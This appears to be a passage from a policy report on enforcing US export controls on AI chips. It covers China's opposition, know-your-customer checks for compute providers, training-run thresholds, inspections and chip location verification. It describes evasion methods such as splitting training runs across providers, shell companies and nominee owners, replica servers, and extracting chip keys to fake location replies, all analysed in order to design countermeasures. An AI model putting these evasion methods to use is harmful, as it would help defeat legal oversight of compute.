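China opposes the American controls outright. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction" (the use of American law outside the United States), according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The Chinese state owns both outlets, so they are reliable about the official position but about little else. Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure, though the 2024 gallium ban is an example of what China can do.

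Both ministries complained that the United States was interfering in trade between Chinese companies and third countries. In China's view, a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia is doing ordinary business with a willing supplier.

For the same reason, China has nothing to gain by enforcing the controls. Suppose a trader brings 1,000 H100s from Malaysia to Shenzhen without a US re-export licence. The trader has broken American law, and Malaysian law if it had no Malaysian permit, but China has gained 1,000 chips that its own industry can't yet match. Chinese customs might seize the chips if the trader lied about their value to avoid tax, but would have no reason to seize them over the missing American licence.

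China limits purchases of foreign chips. According to press reports in 2025, regulators discouraged large technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips, customs officers stepped up checks on them at ports, and officials told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. Regulators also questioned Nvidia about possible tracking features. China probably wanted to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers and depend less on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

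These measures can have the same effect as American enforcement. When a customs officer in Shenzhen stops a crate of smuggled H100s, the chips don't reach a Chinese developer, which is what BIS wants. But BIS can't rely on Chinese checks, because China can relax them whenever its developers need more chips than its factories can supply.

A legal sale to China therefore requires the United States to let the seller ship the chips and China to let the buyer import them. The United States has approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026), published the day after the remote-access rule took effect.

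China's oversight of domestic AI wouldn't help BIS much either. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government can learn a lot about a chatbot's developer this way. But the rules cover what the service produces, not whether its chips arrived legally under American law, and China has no reason to share what it learns with BIS.

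### What Chinese chips do to American leverage

BIS can put pressure on a foreign data centre because the data centre wants more American chips. The strength of that pressure depends on how much better those chips are than the best alternative.

For example, BIS might threaten to cut off chip supplies to a data centre in a country where the agency has little direct power, unless the data centre drops a Chinese customer. If the data centre plans to add computing power equal to 10,000 H100s next year and has no other supplier, it could lose the whole expansion. If Chinese makers can deliver the equivalent of 6,000 H100s, it would lose only 4,000, plus the cost of moving its customers to less familiar hardware and software. A large Chinese contract might be worth more than that.

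Chinese factories would have to produce a lot of chips before this became common. They still lag in several advanced steps, and Chinese developers would probably take most of the early output. Growing supply would therefore first reduce those developers' need for smuggled chips and rented capacity abroad. Exports to places like the Gulf and Southeast Asia would come later. The Gulf deals are based partly on the fear that China will fill any gap quickly. That fear seems premature for the best chips, but less so for chips that only have to run existing models.

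Many Chinese-made chips probably fall under the US foreign direct product rule, because the factories that make them use American equipment or software. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export law. The warning might deter a bank in London or a cloud company in Singapore that also buys from Nvidia. But it can't stop a Chinese factory from selling to a Chinese data centre, and it would have little effect on a foreign company that had already stopped buying American chips.

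Controls on what Chinese factories still have to import would stay effective longest. A maker of AI chips in China needs lithography machines, other production equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and the best versions come largely from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. As China makes more of its own chips, influence will shift from American licences for finished chips towards export decisions by the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments.

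## Checking customers and reporting large training runs

Under the remote-access rule, a data centre's supplier needs a US licence only if it knows that Chinese-owned companies will use enough of the chips. Whether it knows this depends on how carefully somebody has checked the customers. Banks have long had to check their customers under *know-your-customer* rules, and researchers have proposed similar rules for companies that rent out AI chips. These companies could also tell a government when a customer is training an unusually large model, which a chip licence doesn't reveal.

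### How a check would work

Egan and Heim (2023) made a detailed early proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require checks on any customer using as much compute as the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, had needed. They expected this to affect only a few companies.

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 H100s from an American cloud provider for six months. To establish that the company exists, the provider would first collect its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and compare them with government registers.

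The provider would then ask who owns the customer. Egan and Heim use a US Treasury definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would record each owner's name, nationality, home address and identity number. To comply with export law, it would also have to trace the chain of companies from the customer up to its ultimate parent, because the parent may be headquartered outside the owner's home country, as when a Singaporean citizen owns a company based in Shenzhen.

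The customer would also describe in general terms what it wants the chips for, and name anyone it plans to sublet them to. At $4 per chip per hour, this order would cost about $35 million. If the company has five employees and no sales, the provider should ask who is paying, and could refuse access until it gets a clear answer.

Once the rental began, the provider would add up the chip-hours, as it already does for billing. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the 2,000 H100s would set off the first warning after about 73 days and the second after 117, and would reach the threshold after 146. If the provider still hadn't checked the customer by then, it would have to do so or cut off access.

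The provider would report to the government only the customers that matched an official high-risk profile. Signs of high risk could include being on the Entity List, transferring large amounts of data to or from a country of concern, or ordering far more compute than a leading model normally takes.

Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on renting to Chinese companies, which they thought would push those companies towards other suppliers. They did want a licence requirement for large rentals to companies on the Entity List. BIS has since gone much further by covering every company with a Chinese parent.

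Few American banks complied with a similar reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, when regulators didn't enforce it. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp increase in reports and more attempts by customers to avoid them. A cloud provider that turns away the Singapore company loses $35 million in sales, so a small fine for careless checking wouldn't change its behaviour much.

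Cost is less of a concern because few companies rent thousands of AI chips, and those that do usually negotiate with a sales team anyway. Financial institutions spent about $274 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022, but they have to screen far more customers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from checking who customers are to checking what they do. Providers would keep records of each large customer's computing, compare them with what the customer had declared, and cut off customers who broke the rules. The proposal also covers American customers, since a domestic developer could also build a dangerous model.

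### The US proposal of 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal was aimed mainly at hacking rather than chip exports. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report when they knew that a foreign customer's work could produce a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. The proposal defined "knowledge" much as the export regulations do.

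The proposal was very broad. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that it covered resellers, required audits and made providers get government approval for their identification programmes. It also covered services that translate web addresses or deliver web pages faster, which have little to do with training AI. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on businesses and internet users' privacy.

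Those objections are much weaker against a rule that covers only large AI customers. A company that hosts a million small websites would find it expensive to identify all its foreign customers and would learn almost nothing about AI, whereas a company renting 2,000 H100s to one customer already knows that customer is unusual. Egan and Heim suggested light checks for all customers and thorough ones above a threshold.

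BIS does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The remote-access rule of November 2026 didn't complete it either, since that rule amends the export regulations and the 2024 proposal would have changed a separate part of the Commerce Department's rules. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the training reports, although the identity checks came from an order Trump signed in 2021. American cloud providers therefore still seem to have no general duty to identify foreign customers or report their training runs.

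### Red flags and Nvidia's terms

In May 2025, BIS issued guidance listing warning signs that a buyer may be diverting chips. The law firm alert *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) advises companies to add these warning signs to their internal policies, because BIS could count a failure to do so against them in a later case.

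Coalfire's *Cyber Risk Advisory* lists as one warning sign that a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. This would be true of a company set up to evade the controls, but also of almost every honest company that entered the AI cloud business after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Sellers therefore have a reason to ask such customers more questions, but they can't use this sign alone to decide when to refuse a sale.

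The remote-access rule also requires data centres to check who owns their customers, but BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention routine reporting of the results. A data centre that finds no Chinese owner behind a tenant can keep the result on file, and BIS will see it only on request.

According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia's sales staff told cloud partners about the limit verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the limit. An unwritten limit is hard for outsiders to verify.

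For most partners, the limit is now looser than US law. A tenant can have 757 H100s without exceeding the US threshold, and 757 is 49% of about 1,545:

757 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1,545

A partner with more H100s than that would need its supplier to get a US licence well before its Chinese business reached 49%.

By late November, sellers had become much stricter. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that they were refusing to supply "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms. Under the remote-access rule, a neocloud could still rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence. But a seller can't easily predict who its customer will rent chips to, or how many, and a complete ban is simpler to write into a contract.

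Sellers can impose a ban like this much faster than BIS could write one, and a neocloud that needs more chips has a strong reason to obey. But the ban also gives a Chinese company with a legal use for 100 chips a reason to hide who it is. The company can't appeal to anyone, and the neocloud has less reason to look closely at a customer it would have to turn away.

### Laws triggered by the size of a training run

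The European Union and two American states place duties on the developers of large models, which they define by the total compute used in training.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; publish a safety framework if annual revenue is over $500 million |
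| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | If annual revenue is over $500 million, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU law comes closest to requiring reports of training runs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold, or after it learns that the model will, so the Commission may hear about a run before it ends. The developer can then argue that its model doesn't pose the kind of risk the law presumes. Neither state law requires a developer to announce a run when it starts.

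To see how these thresholds compare with the American one for rentals, take a tenant with 758 H100s, just enough to exceed it. An H100 can do up to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that:

758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

The 10^26 threshold would take ten times as long. Larger clusters get there sooner:

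| H100s at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 758 | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 2,000 | 146 days | 4 years |
| 20,000 | 15 days | 146 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times, if the developer kept the same utilisation.

A tenant at the rental threshold would therefore take more than a year to come under the EU's rules for the largest models, and wouldn't realistically reach the level in the state laws. BIS wants to limit what Chinese companies can do even with fairly modest models, while the other three laws address the safety of the largest ones. A government that relied on training thresholds to find export violations would miss most of them.

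Some very large runs would also go unreported. A Singaporean company could rent 17,000 H100s from a Malaysian-owned data centre for six months, which at 40% utilisation is enough for slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. If it offered the model only in Southeast Asia, the EU law wouldn't apply, and California's and New York's probably wouldn't either. Malaysia doesn't require data centres to disclose their customers. The American proposal of 2024 covered US providers and their foreign resellers, so it would have applied only if the data centre was reselling an American service.

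BIS would know about the chips, because the data centre now needs a licence to receive them. But neither the developer nor the data centre's operator would have to report the run to any of these governments.

### Resellers and nominee owners

Much of the check depends on answers from the customer, who may be a reseller rather than the person using the chips. The provider still gets some clues about the users, such as their IP addresses, time zones and device languages. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect this kind of information, but warned that customers can fake much of it. The clues are also ambiguous, because an honest reseller with clients in ten countries will produce a confusing mixture of them.

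The obvious remedy is to require resellers to give their clients' names to the provider. Resellers would have good reason to object, since a large provider could use the names to take their clients. They might agree to give the names to a regulator or an independent auditor instead, but someone would then have to match them with the provider's records.

A nominee owner, who holds shares on someone else's behalf, is harder to detect because the paperwork can be genuine. Owners can also evade the 25% definition by splitting the shares. If five people each own 20% of a company, none is a beneficial owner by shareholding, and the provider has to work out who really controls it. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US ownership register would help with shell companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted US-formed companies from it.

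Banks sometimes commission an investigator's report on the owners of a risky client. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers may need to do the same when a well-funded customer is trying to hide its identity. This seems reasonable for a $35 million order but excessive for a single server.

### Splitting a job among providers

A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can divide its training run. It might train with one provider for six weeks, save the unfinished model and continue with another. This is easier to hide than training at several sites at once, which creates constant traffic between them.

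A developer could split a training run of 10^26 FLOP among four providers, renting 17,000 H100s from each in turn for about six weeks. Each provider would see only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so none would have to report the run under a rule with a 10^26 threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the speed of the computing as well as the total. A cluster of 17,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in under six months, so a provider would have a reason to ask questions on the first day, even if the contract was for only six weeks.

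The speed test won't catch a developer that uses many small clusters. Providers would have to compare their customer lists to do that. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called *private set intersection*, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both lists without revealing any others. They note that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so the government would need to issue guidance or change the law.

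The comparison would also fail if the developer had set up a different shell company for each provider, because the lists would have no names in common. Comparing the identity numbers of the ultimate owners would work better, but those numbers are only as reliable as the original ownership checks. American law makes it a crime to split up bank transactions to avoid a report, even if the money was legally obtained. A similar offence for compute would at least let prosecutors bring charges if a former employee reported the scheme.

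### What a provider can see

Providers know which chips a customer has and for how long, which is enough to calculate a firm upper limit on the size of a training run. In six months, the Singapore company's 2,000 H100s could do at most about 3.1 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. The provider can therefore rule out a run of 10^26 operations on those chips without looking at the customer's code or data. Customers would struggle to falsify these records because the provider makes them.

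A provider's records don't show how much training the customer did elsewhere. California's threshold of 10^26 operations includes compute used for fine-tuning and other later changes to a model, so a provider that hosts only the last stage can't tell whether the total has passed the threshold.

It is also much harder to tell what the chips are doing. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to be recognisable by steady chip use, regular communication between chips and little outside traffic. Providers can often measure all of these without seeing the customer's data. In one experiment, software using such measurements told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

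Even 95% accuracy may not be good enough. A provider might host 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that it should report. If its software classified each kind of job correctly 95% of the time, it would catch 9 or 10 of the runs but also flag about 50 of the other 990 jobs. A regulator would receive about five false reports for every true one. The provider could investigate before reporting, as Heim and colleagues recommend, but it would have to rely heavily on what the customer told it.

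The task has probably become harder since then. Developers now do a lot of training by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. To a provider monitoring power use and network traffic, this may look like a finished model answering users' questions.

A provider could settle the matter by reading the customer's code, but few AI companies would accept that, since their code and trained models are among their most valuable property. Some providers offer *confidential computing*, which uses features of the chip to hide a customer's work even from the data centre. In principle, the same features could let a customer prove one fact, such as which data it trained on, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

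None of these methods provides an independent check on a company that trains models in its own data centres, as Google does. The provider and the developer then share an interest in finishing the training run quickly and without attracting attention. Heim and colleagues propose outside inspections and whistleblower protection here, and suggest that governments could make a company's access to new chips depend on accurate reporting.

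## Checking where chips are

A seller may know who bought 1,000 H100s but not where the chips are a year later. BIS can send someone to check or trace the shipping papers. A newer method estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal.

### Visits by American officials

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its visits to foreign customers end-use checks. A pre-licence check tests whether a buyer is genuine before BIS approves the sale, while a post-shipment verification checks whether the goods arrived and how the buyer is using them. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The total covers everything BIS controls, so only some of the checks involved AI chips.

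The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how specialists at BIS pick high-risk shipments using shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. They then notify an export control officer, who visits the buyer. A specialist rates the result as favourable, unfavourable or "unverified", meaning the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused access or had disappeared. An unfavourable or unverified rating should put the company on a watch list or start an investigation.

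The host government has to allow the visit, as Singapore did in 2025. In China, BIS has to go through the Ministry of Commerce, which delayed many visits for long periods. BIS responded in October 2022 by threatening to put a company on a list of unverified buyers if the host government held up a check for 60 days, and to move the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. Checks in mainland China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. The threat probably helped, although China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter.

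### Too few officers

In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, though the two counts may not cover the same jobs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* gives an older count of 11 officers in nine places, including Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, Dubai and, most recently, Taiwan and Finland. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) reports that officers often cover several countries and that dozens of countries have none.

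Export control officers made about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. If 12 of them did all that work, each made about 135 visits:

1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 12 ≈ 135

That is more than one every two working days, on top of the travel and paperwork.

Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment check, or roughly one in 14,600. Most exports are ordinary goods that don't need inspection, so the low rate is less worrying than what auditors found about the 642 checks. BIS had left 99 of them open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but BIS hadn't closed the files on time, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had failed to put companies with bad results on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because BIS's computer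 system can't send reminders.

The 23 missed checks covered goods worth only about $1.75 million, so they may not have let much through. Kessler has asked for money to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, which would pay for many more visits. But the backlog suggests that more staff won't be enough unless BIS also acts on what its officers find.

### Serial numbers and stickers

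*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how to inspect a data centre. The company first sends its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors count the chips, read the serial numbers on a random sample, take photographs and compare everything with the records.

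The sample should come from the list of chips that ought to be there. If the inspectors simply choose chips from the racks, they will see only chips that nobody has removed. Suppose a data centre received 10,000 H100s and secretly sold 500. The inspectors pick 60 serial numbers from the list and ask to see those chips. The chance that all 60 are still there is:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

The inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the company sold only 100 chips, the chance falls to about 45%, and the inspectors would need to check roughly 300 chips to get back to 95%.

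These checks depend on an accurate list of the chips at each site. BIS's records show what exporters have shipped over the years, not what a site holds today. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although BIS has required them from data centres with a special pre-approved status. BIS or an auditor could also trace a sample of chips through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receipts, but a smuggler can forge these documents.

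Smugglers can also fake the hardware. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The men allegedly replaced machines that were already gone with non-working replicas bearing makers' labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. An inspector can guard against replicas by having staff switch on a machine and verifying the chip's identity cryptographically, but this takes longer than checking labels.

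Even a perfect inspection shows only where the chips were that day. A company could pass on Monday and ship 500 chips on Tuesday, and BIS might not return for years. If the company knows the date in advance, it can also bring chips back for the visit. Surprise visits are difficult when BIS needs the host government's permission and the owner's cooperation.

Video inspections are cheaper than visits, so BIS could do them more often. An auditor tells staff where to point the camera and asks them to hold up a code to show that the feed is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate this below a visit because AI can now fake live video. They also suggest asking a company to send a particular chip to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This wouldn't disrupt data centres much, since they already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 chips). Cheating would be more expensive and risky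 but still possible, because a smuggler could fly one chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within 48 hours.

### Timing a reply from the chip

*Location verification* is a way to confirm roughly where a chip is without visiting it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, favoured timing a signal over using GPS. GPS is more precise, but it is easier to fake, and its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls.

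The method works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the figure used in *AI compute governance*, an online essay on verifying chip locations. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

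maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company declares that its H100s are in Johor, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a signed reply from one of them in 2 milliseconds. That chip must be within 200 kilometres of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would take at least about 26 milliseconds to reply.

| Fastest reply | Farthest the chip can be from Singapore | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
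|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | No |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Only just |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes, or in Johor with a slow connection |

A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow reply proves little, because a busy network or an indirect cable route also adds delay. The landmark would therefore repeat the test and keep the fastest result. A 2-millisecond reply proves that the chip isn't in China, which is usually what BIS wants to know, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because the 200-kilometre circle also includes Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam.

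A smuggler can't beat the test by relaying messages through an ordinary computer in Johor, because that computer can't sign the random number and has to wait for the chip in Shenzhen to do it. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and faster connections could make a chip appear closer than it is. This is a real danger if regulators estimate distance from typical internet speeds, but it matters much less if they use the physical limit. Even a radio signal travelling at the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, would need more than 17 milliseconds to get from Singapore to Shenzhen and back.

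### Keys, firmware and nearby servers

A location check based on response time is reliable only if the chip's secret key stays in the chip. Someone who extracted the key could load it onto a cheap computer in Johor, which would answer within 2 milliseconds while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this possible for someone with physical access, which a smuggler has. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to extract 1,000 keys. Tee and Happel propose instead identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key, which would help with future chips but not with those already sold.

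The firmware, the basic software built into the chip, also has to sign its reply quickly. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the landmark can't safely subtract that time, the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark grows by 500 kilometres.

There must also be a landmark server nearby. The think tank's researchers estimate that the world would need 100 to 500 of these servers, at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The servers would need protection, because anyone who controlled one could report false times.

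Researchers have already demonstrated a basic location check on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as reference points. Another test shows why nearby servers matter. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) measured signal travel times between a rented cloud chip and 30 places around the world. The results put the chip within a circle with a radius of 3,168 kilometres and ruled out 9 of 11 false locations. A circle that size around Singapore would include Shenzhen.

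The biggest limitation is that a smuggled chip doesn't have to reply, and chips in a crate or in a data centre with no internet connection can't. BIS would therefore need a register of which chips should be replying and where. For chips in transit, American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

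With such a register, officials can identify the chips that fail to reply. If 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia should reply and 98,000 do, officials have 2,000 to ask about. Some will be broken or in storage, but 2,000 is a far more realistic number for a couple of dozen officials to check than 100,000. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends one central system for timing replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

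### What Nvidia now requires

The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that by December 2025 Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia described its planned monitoring service as optional and read-only, meaning the software couldn't change how a chip worked. It later released the service as Fleet Intelligence.

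On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service to show where their chips are (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The company says it wants to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each equals two H100s, that is only about 1% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had been sold by the end of 2025.

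The requirement has a large technical gap. Nvidia says the service can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. H100s and H200s belong to the earlier Hopper generation, so they can appear in the inventory but can't prove their identity with a signed reply. A dishonest owner might be able to keep reporting H100s after moving them out of the building.

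The customer also installs the software, and could leave it off chips it has resold. Nvidia can compare the chips that report with its sales records, but many chips reach data centres through server makers and resellers, so those records may not show where each chip should be. Nvidia also has an interest in not finding smugglers among its customers, so CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers.

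### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on chip locations. The bill originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose them. That July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee kept the longer deadline in the version it passed unanimously in March 2026.

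The March version of the bill gives the department a good deal of choice in how to check chip locations, though people often describe it as a tracking mandate. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the department could accept facility inspections, companies' own statements or timed replies. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which don't have to be random or unannounced. The department could therefore satisfy the law with scheduled visits, which are the easiest kind to prepare for.

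Licence holders would also have to tell BIS if they got credible information that a chip was somewhere unauthorised or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism. These reports could be valuable even without timed replies, because a server maker may hear about missing chips long before an officer visits.

In December 2026 the bill's supporters were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A senior House Republican released the full text on 8 December, and it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). A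 former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access, which BIS already does by regulation.

These measures were not law when the text came out, although the House could vote on them that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so they have a good chance of becoming law. If the one-year deadline survives, the department may not have to impose location checks until late 2027.

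### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. But Nvidia now requires its own customers to use location software, which makes it hard to argue that location checks can't work on newer chips.

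The more serious objection is about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory mechanisms could give attackers new ways into the chips. In CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters reply that the bill forbids backdoors and kill switches, but the clause they quote says only that the Act doesn't *require* mechanisms such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one. Their better argument is that the method doesn't need a kill switch, because the chip only has to sign a number. Poorly written software could still create a weakness, so outside experts should be able to test it. Nvidia has helped by publishing the code of its monitoring agent.

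Cost is a weaker objection. By the estimates above, the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million. Even the high figure for the landmarks is about a tenth of the $122 million that BIS's enforcement unit had in fiscal 2026. But these estimates leave out the register and the inspections that would follow a missing reply, which could easily cost more than the landmarks. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

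Foreign customers may also distrust chips that report their location to an American company. Some could switch to Huawei, though probably not while its chips lag far behind Nvidia's. A customer in Malaysia might even welcome the software if it made American licences easier to get.

China's suspicions are harder to answer. Its cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, which the company denies, and in July 2026 Beijing denounced the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Publishing the location software's code can show what that software does, but it can't prove that the rest of the chip has no hidden functions. Beijing also has a reason to object to software with no backdoor, since it could expose smuggling that benefits Chinese developers. The suspicion matters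 most for legal sales. If China refuses H200s because it thinks the United States can track or disable them, the United States loses customers whose purchases it had decided to allow.

### Location doesn't identify the user

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. In Johor, 1,000 H100s could all answer the Singapore landmark within 2 milliseconds while a Chinese-owned company rented them all. That rental would exceed the American threshold of about 758 H100s, but the replies wouldn't show it. Nvidia's software also records how hard each chip is working, which might reveal that somebody is using the whole cluster, but not who it is.

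Avellar and Grunewald treat where the chips are, who is using them and what they are used for as separate things to verify. For rented chips, they propose that auditors compare what a cloud company provides to each customer with what it has declared. BIS doesn't yet use such audits for export controls. The audits would become more important if location checks worked well, because a Chinese company that could no longer get smuggled chips would have more reason to rent.

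## Front companies, false buyers and rerouted shipments

Chips that reach China illegally are often bought in sales that look ordinary. A buyer orders servers through a company with no obvious link to China, signs a form naming a false end user, and has an intermediary ship the servers to China. American prosecutors announced five cases of roughly this kind between November 2025 and October 2026. Singapore is prosecuting a similar one.

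### Five American cases

| Case | Goods | Route | Charges and known pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly so | From US warehouses to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty; two others charged |
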